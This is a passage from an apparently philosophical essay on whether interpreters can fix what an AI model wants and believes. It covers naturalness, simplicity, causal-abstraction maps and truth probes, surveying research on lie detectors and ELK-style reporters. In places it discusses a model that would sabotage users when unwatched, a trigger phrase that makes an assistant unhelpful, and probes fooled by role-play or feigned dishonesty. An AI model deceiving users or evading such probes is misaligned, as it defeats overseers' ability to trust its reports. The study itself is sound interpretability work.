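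Naturalness may still matter indirectly. If it is more reasonable to generalise about natural properties, then the concepts we use for generalising will tend to refer to natural properties, though concepts with other uses need not. For example, someone who understands the word "grue" but refuses to make predictions with it is behaving sensibly if the word means grue, but would be ignoring good evidence if it meant green.

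The paper's main example is moral. In Utilitas, people blame one another for failing to produce as much pleasure as possible. In Kantopia, they blame one another for acting in ways that they couldn't will as a general law. Both communities use the word "wrong" in the same way. They blame a person for an action when they judge that it was wrong and that there was no excuse, and not otherwise. If a Utilitan and a Kantopian argue about whether it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, they seem to disagree about the same thing. "Wrong" must then refer to the same property in both communities, even though their theories of it differ.

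Williams explains this by asking which interpretation makes the Utilitans' blame reasonable. He assumes, for illustration, that the Kantopians have the right theory. If "wrong" in Utilitas meant "fails to produce as much pleasure as possible", the Utilitans would be blaming people for something that doesn't deserve blame. If it means wrong, they blame people for a good reason but are mistaken about which actions are wrong. They may have made this mistake after careful thought, so the second interpretation makes them more reasonable.

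They also withhold blame when they judge that an action isn't wrong, which rules out narrower meanings such as "deceptive in pursuit of self-interest". If "wrong" meant this, they would have no good reason to withhold blame, because an action that isn't deceptive could still deserve blame for something else.

Some philosophers have tried to get the same result from naturalness by arguing that moral properties are highly natural. Williams objects that other properties of actions may be equally natural. A community of egoists might think that an action is wrong if it fails to serve the interests of the person who does it. Serving one's own interests could have a basic role in economics or psychology, and so be as natural as any moral property. It would also fit what the egoists say better than a moral property would. "Wrong" would then mean something else in their language, and we would not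 disagree with them about what is wrong.

Williams's explanation doesn't apply to everyone. Suzy, for example, blames people for what she judges to be wrong, but she also has a basic rule that any action that fails to produce as much pleasure as possible is wrong. She didn't reach this rule by reflection, and nothing could make her give it up. One interpretation makes sense of her blame and another of her rule, but none makes sense of both. Williams accepts that there may be no definite fact about what she means.

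Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) explains what the paper assumes. Perceptions and intentions get their content from their causal connections to the world and from their functions. A person's beliefs and desires are then the ones that make her most reasonable, given what she perceives and how she acts. Finally, words get their meaning from the thoughts people conventionally express with them.

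This approach could break the tie between the plain and reversed interpretations of the assistant, which naturalness could not do. If there are good reasons to help people and no good reasons to want them unhelped, the plain interpretation makes the assistant more reasonable. Every tie over motives would go to the more decent interpretation, which some readers may find too easy, but there is a tie only when both interpretations fit the system's dispositions equally well. A system that would sabotage its users if nobody were watching has different dispositions from one that wouldn't, so the interpretation that it wants to help would fit badly.

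### What an interpreter would need to know about a model

The 2007 argument requires names and predicates. Williams mentions that we could apply it to thought if thinkers have a language of thought, an inner code in which they store the sentences they believe. To interpret the assistant this way, we would need to find internal symbols that combine as words do, and some way to tell which combinations it accepts. We couldn't use the sentences it writes instead, because it also writes fiction and reports other people's opinions. If the assistant has no such code, neither the permutation argument nor the arithmetical interpretation applies to its thoughts. The exchange of worlds would still apply, because it doesn't depend on thoughts having parts.

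The later account requires inputs and outputs that already have content. When a user writes that her sauce has curdled, the assistant might be receiving information about a sauce or only about a string of characters. When it replies, it might be advising her to lower the heat or only producing more characters. In the 2020 book, functions help settle such questions, and a system's functions plausibly depend on its history. But a model may first learn to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. These two stages of training suggest different functions, and an interpreter would have to explain which one counts, or how they combine.

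We would also need to know which reasons apply to the assistant. If it has an internal state that makes it refuse requests, we could ask, by analogy with "wrong", what the state would have to represent for the refusals to be reasonable. The state would then represent harmfulness rather than the presence of the word "poison", because only harmfulness is a good reason to refuse a request. This would hold even if the assistant sometimes misjudged what was harmful. But if the word "poison" triggers the state directly, whatever else the assistant has learned, the assistant is like Suzy, and there may be no definite answer about what the state represents. And if nothing counts as a good reason for a system of this kind to refuse or comply, we can't choose the interpretation that makes its refusals most reasonable.

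## Simplicity as a measurable substitute for naturalness

An interpreter who doesn't know what is reasonable for the assistant can't choose between interpretations by naturalness alone, because nobody can work out how natural "helpful" is. Lewis's measure would require defining it in terms of properties like charge and mass. Computer scientists have another measure of simplicity, which doesn't depend on physics and applies to anything we can write down. It looks like a promising substitute for naturalness when interpreting AI models, because their weights and outputs are already in a form that computers can process.

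### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself can output it. To compare two interpretations of the assistant, we would write out the credences and values that each assigns to it and see which description has the shorter program.

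No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that string's complexity could then be no greater than the length of the short program, which is far below a million bits. In practice, we can only find upper limits. A string's complexity is no greater than the length of any program that prints it, but somebody may later find a shorter program.

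The answer also depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c,

where K_L(x) is the complexity of x measured in L. The proof uses a translator, which is a program written in L that can run any program written in M. If we put the translator in front of the shortest M program for x, we get an L program for x. The translator has the same length whatever x is, and we can write one in the other direction too, so the constant depends only on the two languages.

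The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can matter a great deal when we compare two particular interpretations. Suppose that Language 1 has a basic command for "helpful" and Language 2 has one for "stelpful" (helpful if and only if the number of stars is odd). Each language can define the other's command in 30 bits. With invented figures, the complexities might be:

| Interpretation | Language 1 | Language 2 |
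|---|---|---|
| Plain: the assistant wants to be helpful | 400 bits | 430 bits |
| Mixed: the assistant wants to be stelpful | 430 bits | 400 bits |

An interpretation's length differs by at most 30 bits between the languages, as the theorem requires. But the two interpretations are only 30 bits apart, so changing the language reverses their order, just as changing the basic terms did for green and grue. To guarantee the same order in both languages, the gap must be more than 60 bits, twice the constant.

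No rival of this kind could produce such a gap, because we get the mixed interpretation by adding a short instruction about the stars to the plain one. It can't be more complex by much more than the length of that instruction, whereas a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes many thousands of bits. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the cases where we most need one, and somebody still has to choose the language. On the corresponding question about definitions, Lewis thought the world itself supplied the basic terms.

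### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Even if we ignore this difficulty and choose an ordinary programming language, simplicity can favour absurd interpretations, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent.

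People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's policy π specifies what it does in each situation. A planner and a goal are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that this planner, given this goal, would produce exactly this behaviour. Like Lewis's interpreter of Karl, the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help.

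Every goal is compatible with every policy, because the planner could ignore the goal and produce the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that is trying to serve someone. The result implies that, whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a goal under which its performance shortfall is at least half of the worst possible one.

Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler theories, doesn't solve this problem, because some of the simplest compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning they only restate the policy. The first three pairs in this table are degenerate. The other two are a sensible pair for the assistant and the negation of that pair.

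| Pair | Goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Every action scores 0 | Ignores the goal and follows the policy |
| Greedy | An action scores 1 if the policy chooses it, and 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Anti-greedy | An action scores −1 if the policy chooses it, and 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Sensible | Helping users | Plans fairly well, with some mistakes |
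| Negated | Leaving users unhelped | Does what the sensible planner would do if given the opposite goal |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour. In the negated pair, the goal is already reversed and the planner reverses it again before acting, so the two reversals cancel out. In symbols, the negated planner −p follows the rule −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. Any compatible pair contains the policy, since running the planner on the goal produces it. A few lines of code then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose that the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits, and that 20 bits are enough for these conversions. Then no degenerate pair takes more than 1,020 bits. The negated pair is also within 20 bits of the sensible one, however long that is, because changing two signs turns either into the other.

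The proof assumes a language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit we could invent a language that writes the sensible pair as "0" and makes everything else extremely long. They also say nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, and that the constant between languages "can be arbitrarily large". But the conversions only change signs and look for the highest score, which is easy to write in any ordinary language.

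They conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible pair for a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person can give different answers when the questions come in a different order. A sensible pair has to include specific assumptions about all this, and the policy alone doesn't determine which ones.

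This evidence is about people, and the assistant might have a simpler goal and a better planner than people do. The shortest description of its policy might even be that it helps users and plans well. But we could get the greedy pair by adding 20 bits to that description, so the sensible pair could be shorter by at most 20 bits. A difference that small could disappear if we measured length in another language.

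Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that degenerate pairs still do well. Counting only the goal's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose goal is trivial, and counting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pairs, whose planner is equally trivial. We could require the goal and the planner to be about equally complex, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of all situations with the greedy pair in the rest could meet that requirement.

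### Can naturalness exclude the degenerate pairs?

Under the greedy pair, the assistant wants to do whatever its policy does, which can mean two things. If the assistant wants to do whatever it turns out to do, it would have been just as satisfied with answer B, so the goal doesn't explain why it gave answer A. If it wants to perform the particular actions in its policy, it wants to give a recipe in one situation, refuse a request in another and book a table in a third. These actions have little in common except that they belong to the policy, which makes the content gerrymandered. A preference for natural contents therefore excludes the greedy pair, and it excludes the anti-greedy pair for the same reason.

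Program length and naturalness disagree here because program length applies to the whole pair, while naturalness applies to what the assistant wants. The greedy pair is short because it adds almost nothing to the policy. This distinction only helps if we measure naturalness by similarity, or simply accept that helping people is more natural than an arbitrary list of actions. If we used definition length, the list might be shorter than a physical definition of "helpful".

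The indifferent pair is harder to exclude because it assigns the assistant no desires at all, so it has no gerrymandered ones. Everything strange about it is in the planner. It even satisfies Lewis's definition of fit, since A is at least as good as B if both are worth nothing. Sider's version of the constraint does better than Lewis's because it also requires a natural relation between what a system wants and what it does, and a planner that ignores every goal and follows a list does not provide one. We can also appeal to the Rationalization Principle, which says that Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does, since an assistant that cares about nothing has no reason to do anything.

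Naturalness cannot exclude the negated pair, in which the assistant aims to leave users unhelped but chooses the worst action for that goal. Leaving users unhelped is about as natural a goal as helping them, and looking for the worst action is as simple as looking for the best. But the negated pair implies that the assistant almost always fails at its goal, so we can exclude it by assuming that agents generally do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative" and argue that no amount of observation could supply them. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Lewis would say that these assumptions belong to the common-sense theory of persons.

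Unfortunately, the reversed interpretation passes this test. Under this interpretation, the assistant wants to leave the user unhelped and believes that A will do so. Its planning is sound because the second reversal is in its beliefs.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann end with a case in which it might help to look inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. Each explanation combines a different desire with a different belief, and both predict that she will call.

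If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might be able to tell. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, reading the program only helps if the parts labelled "chance of winning" and "Bob's behaviour" stand for those things. A neural network has no labels, so researchers have to propose an algorithm and then find activations that correspond to its steps.

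Researchers often use a method called causal abstraction to test proposals about which algorithm a network implements. The researcher chooses an algorithm and a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. She runs the network on one input and records the activations that the map assigns to a certain step. She then runs the network on a second input, replaces those activations with the recorded values, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is stricter than Lewis's notion of fit because the algorithm has to predict what the network does when someone intervenes on it, as well as what it does otherwise.

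### Thousands of explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and then combine the results.

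The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task without the rest, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

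Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

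The counts would have been higher without a convention about labels. Each labelling divides a neuron's activations into two ranges, and we could call either range 1 and the other 0. Méloux and colleagues always labelled the larger range 1, to avoid counting trivial variants separately. This makes sense for logic gates, but we can't settle by convention which state of the assistant means "helpful" and which means "unhelpful", because the plain and reversed interpretations differ on that point.

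Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They also consider the view that we don't need a unique explanation as long as the ones we have let us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view may suit an engineer who wants to repair a model, but not someone who wants to log a model's thoughts, because the log is supposed to record the intermediate steps, and the explanations differ on those.

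Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from modern language models, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### When the map does all the work

In the XOR experiments, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers usually allow more than this, because large networks tend to spread information over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any one-to-one map, however complicated, between a layer's activations and a new set of variables. They prove that we can then match any network that performs a task perfectly with any algorithm for that task.

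Their theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. Every layer must have some possible activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have enough neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and it must perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks, though some can fail. The proof works roughly like this:

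1. Different inputs produce different activations, so the activations contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover it.
2. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself. It stores the result of each step in a separate variable and keeps the remaining information in others.
3. When a researcher changes one of these variables, she usually gets a combination that the network would never produce. To continue the test, she has to turn the combination back into activations. The map can assign it to any unused activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

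The algorithm passes every test only because the map contains the algorithm. The network contributes little more than a record of the input and a way of producing each output. Williams's arithmetical interpretation succeeded similarly, using a catalogue built to make the right sentences true.

Sutter and colleagues tried to train three kinds of map, because proving that such a map can exist doesn't show that researchers would ever find one. The first kind could match a step only to particular neurons. The second was linear, which here means it could rotate or reflect the axes of the activation space. The third was another neural network, which could bend the space in complicated ways.

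Sutter and colleagues first used a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs and output whether both pairs matched or both failed to match. Linear maps matched the network well to an algorithm that checks each pair separately, except in the third layer, where accuracy fell substantially. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network no longer represented the two results separately in the third layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. The non-linear maps failed with one algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to fit it.

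The experiments also covered Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation was "Juana". The algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and chooses the other. Only the two larger models learned to give the correct name, and the largest started to learn this after about 3,000 training steps. But a non-linear map could match the algorithm almost perfectly with the largest model at every stage, including before any training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

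The results changed when the test sentences used names that the researchers hadn't used to train the map. The non-linear map then failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a good map should also work on new cases. This seems right, and it doesn't require linearity. But it can't rule out every rival interpretation, because there are some conditions we can't test a map under, such as a different number of stars.

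### Linear maps as an eligibility constraint

Restricting researchers to linear maps has much the same purpose as Lewis's appeal to naturalness, which is to rule out some candidates however well they fit. Without the restriction, every algorithm fits, so we can't use fit to determine which one the network uses. The restriction requires each step of an algorithm to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, or to several directions together, so a map can't treat similar activations in unrelated ways to make an algorithm fit.

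Unlike Lewis's constraint on what a state can represent, this one restricts which states can represent something. It is closer to Sider's requirement that reference not be a gerrymandered relation. An algorithm with ordinary steps can fail the linear test because the only map connecting it to the network is too complicated.

The restriction to linear maps would be easy to justify if we knew that networks store information linearly, but researchers often look for evidence of this with methods that already assume it. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps became more accurate as the language model got better at the task, while their most complicated map was highly accurate throughout. They are inclined to count this in favour of linear storage, but admit that they can't support it with a formal argument. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even they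 may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case, and say that anyone without a reason to expect linear storage will have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a similar debate in neuroscience, where researchers often use linear maps to compare brains with computational models. Critics have called these maps both too permissive and unnecessarily restrictive. The paper also says that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation for a causal variable, but Sutter and colleagues cite what they call strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as "linear". Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two directions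 to capture rather than one, and many researchers would still call that linear.

Another defence of linear maps is that they find information the network itself can use. Each layer begins by multiplying its inputs by a matrix, which is a linear operation, so later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. A more complicated map might find information that is present in the activations but that the network never uses. This is a better reason than convenience because it is about the system we are interpreting. But it supports only a preference for linear maps, not a requirement, since several layers together can also extract information in non-linear ways.

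Whether something is linear also depends on how we describe the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* uses a relevant fact about redescription.

This 2026 paper points out that we can translate a network's states one for one into new states and preserve any exact match with an algorithm. It also says that an exact match shows that the network and the algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the network represents each step. A direction in the old description may become a curve in the new one, much as a short definition became a long one when we changed the basic terms. But here we have a reason to prefer one description, because engineers know which numbers the machine stores and multiplies, whereas nobody has a full list of Lewis's perfectly natural properties.

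Even the linear restriction may be too weak. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps pick out spurious features, which combine causally unrelated features of a network to imitate the step the researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that could only rotate the axes were too limited for some harder tasks, but more flexible linear maps were more likely to find spurious features. *Parasite Features* recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking carefully whether the apparent causes are real. Researchers who require a linear map therefore still have to choose how flexible it may be.

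### What a linear map could settle about the assistant

Suppose researchers find a direction in the assistant's activations that is active exactly when the assistant is about to give a helpful answer. They can label the direction "helpful", but if the number of stars is odd, "stelpful" fits equally well. Both labels use the same linear map, so the restriction gives us no reason to prefer either.

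Simplicity doesn't decide between the plain and reversed interpretations either. If one end of a direction stands for "this will help" and the other for "this won't help", we can swap the labels and the map is still linear. To choose between them, we would have to know how the state arose or what would make the assistant's beliefs reasonable.

A linear map could be more useful with the assistant that gives useless answers whenever a message contains a certain rare phrase. The phrase might interfere with the assistant's answer or change its goal. We can write these explanations as two algorithms with the same outputs. Sufficiently complicated maps could match both algorithms to the network, but perhaps only one would match with linear maps. Researchers could look for a direction in the network that represents the goal, copy its value from a run on a message without the phrase into a run on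 a message with it, and see whether the assistant starts helping again. If it did, and the result held up with new messages, that would be evidence that the phrase works by changing the goal.

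## A test case of truth against what people would say

Researchers have found directions in language models that separate true sentences from false ones, at least in their first tests. A direction that represented truth would be very useful for thought logging, because it could show whether a model believes what it writes. But most people know that Paris is in France, and many have written it, so a direction that is active for "The city of Paris is in France" could represent that the sentence is true, that people often assert it, or that a person would say it here. Researchers can test sentences on which these interpretations differ, which they can't do for "helpful" and "helpful if and only if the number of stars is odd".

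### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations. To make a truth probe, a researcher labels some sentences true or false, runs the model on them and records the activations. She then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without the sentences. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the score for a sentence is

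σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations at one layer when the model reaches the sentence's full stop, and μ is the average of h over the training sentences. Training finds the list of numbers w, which is the "truth direction", and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0 also separates the sentences perfectly, but it scores every false sentence above every true one.

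A probe with a high AUROC, like a complicated map, may be picking up information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* illustrates this worry with a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves and computed the board from it. To check, the researchers edited the activations that the probes relied on, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

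This kind of editing shows that the model uses a state, but the researcher still has to choose a label for it. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point out that the Othello results look very different if researchers classify the game in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They worry that researchers may likewise choose the label "true" because it is the concept they already have.

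### What each candidate predicts

Suppose a probe separates true from false sentences about where cities are. The table lists four things the probe's direction might represent and the scores we should expect for other sentences in each case.

| What the direction represents | A true negation, such as "Paris is not in Australia" | A popular misconception | A truth that few people have written about |
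|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | High | Low | High, if the model has the information |
| People widely assert it | Low, because few people bother to say it | High | Low |
| A person would say it here | Depends on the speaker | High, if the speaker shares the misconception | Depends on what the speaker knows |
| It is true and resembles the training sentences | Low, if the training sentences had no negations | Low | Low, if the topic or wording is too different |

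Models make mistakes, so a direction that represents truth could still be active for a misconception the model has learned. A misconception is a fair test only if we have other reasons to think the model has the correct information.

"A person would say it here" is the hardest candidate to test because what a person would say can change with the context. The next sentence on a conspiracy theorist's website is likely to differ from the next sentence in a textbook, so a model that predicts both needs some way to keep track of who is writing.

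### Searching for truth without labels

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the danger of confusing what is true with what a person would think is true. They considered training a "reporter" to answer questions using the information inside another model. Suppose a restaurant has closed for good but its website still confirms bookings, and the model represents both facts. Asked whether the user has a table, one reporter answers no. Another answers yes, because a human looking at the website would think so. If the people supplying the training answers believe the website, training favours the wrong reporter. If they supply answers only in cases they fully understand, both reporters do equally well.

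Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2022 to do without people's answers. They assumed that a model's knowledge would be consistent, and looked for a direction with that consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain and criticise the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It starts with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After adjusting the activations so that the words "Yes" and "No" stand out less, the researcher trains a probe to give each version a probability. Training tries to minimise the penalty

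(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²,

where p₁ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p₂ is the probability for the "No" version. The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

The penalty is 0.01 whether the probabilities are 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" or the reverse, so we can't tell from consistency alone which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave more correct answers, so they still needed to know some of the answers.

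Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question mentions an animal, and do the opposite if it doesn't. Its penalty would be zero, although its answers would have nothing to do with what is true. They also proved that, after a small correction to the formula, we can reverse both probabilities for any questions we like without changing the penalty, because the two changes cancel out, as they do when we exchange worlds.

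These proofs don't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, each prompt reported whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

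A subtler experiment did not include Alice's opinion about the text in question. She had answered earlier questions about the topics of texts correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by Burns's method gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other methods that also used no labels got most of the companies right.

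"Alice's opinion" is also only one possible label for the direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the film experiment, it might only track whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. Another experiment could separate the two explanations, for example by having Alice express her opinion in other words.

In all these experiments, a probe trained on the correct answers worked well, so the activations still contained information about them. But people have to supply those answers, which brings back the problem of the two reporters. That problem would be most serious for a system that had information no person had.

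In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also argued that consistency isn't enough to identify truth. They found that Burns's method sometimes picked out features unrelated to truth, and that probes Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels failed on negated versions of the sentences.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that the failure on negations depends on the layer being probed. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means they ranked false sentences like "The city of Paris is not in France" above true ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". We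 would expect this if the direction tracked whether a city and a country go together, regardless of the word "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences also worked well on negations.

Arithmetic is also evidence against the "widely asserted" interpretation. Few people have probably ever written "13 + 71 = 84", so a probe can't easily learn to recognise such sums by their popularity. Yet a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual sentences.

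The same probes did much worse on sentences that required several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. Their harder sentences were also longer, so difficulty may not fully explain the drop.

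*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported better results, with probes trained on simple statements generalising well, including to question answering. But *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are almost at right angles to one another, and gives this as the reason probes fail to transfer.

However, right angles can be misleading. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show that activations in their data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of the angle between two directions can be noise. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that varied, the angle between two probes explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle.

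Ying and colleagues tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. On two further tests, the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then went against the user's expectations, and Ying and colleagues counted them as lies.

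In the second test, a probe that tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0, because it would have given the highest scores to the statements that counted as lies. One that tracked what a person in that role would say would have scored close to 1. The result was about 0.55, which fits neither candidate. Training a probe on all the data together produced a direction that worked in every case, but researchers had to know which cases to include.

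Role-play also causes problems for probes in newer tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who deny known facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the characters' beliefs. Many failed, especially when comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same character.

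Wording affects how well probes work even when nobody is playing a role. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to sentences, translated them, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Probes on one Llama model had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements before these changes, but did worse as the sentences became less like ordinary text. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences, so the drop came from the model's activations separating true from false less clearly, not from old probes failing to transfer.

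This might be because the model represents truth but fails to recognise what an altered sentence means, rather than because it represents only "true in sentences like the training ones". Someone who misreads bad handwriting can also lose track of whether a sentence is true, and we don't conclude that she has a special concept of truth for neat handwriting.

Haller and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC well above 0.5 on the original wording. The activations therefore distinguish truths from at least some popular falsehoods, which is hard to explain if they only reflect popularity. The result would be stronger if a probe trained on cities had done the same.

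### From a direction to a belief

A direction that tracks truth perfectly might still have nothing to do with what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four criteria for belief representations in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- Accuracy: the representation should be correct in cases where we would expect the system to be right.
- Coherence: the system's attitudes should fit together, for example by not treating a sentence and its negation as both true.
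- Uniformity: the system should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the representation should help to produce what the system does.

"Widely asserted" does badly on coherence. Many people say that coffee is good for you and many say that it is bad for you, so a direction that tracks popularity could score both claims highly. "True and resembles the training sentences" does badly on uniformity, which counts against patching together one state for geography and another for arithmetic, and so has some of the same effect as a preference for natural contents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* acknowledges that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations at all. For instance, an interpretationist could credit a model with beliefs even if no uniform internal state underlay them.

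"What a person would say here" can satisfy all four criteria if the person is well informed and consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remain a problem for future methods. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs are often fairly coherent. Adding more consistency requirements would therefore not guarantee that a probe finds the model's own beliefs.

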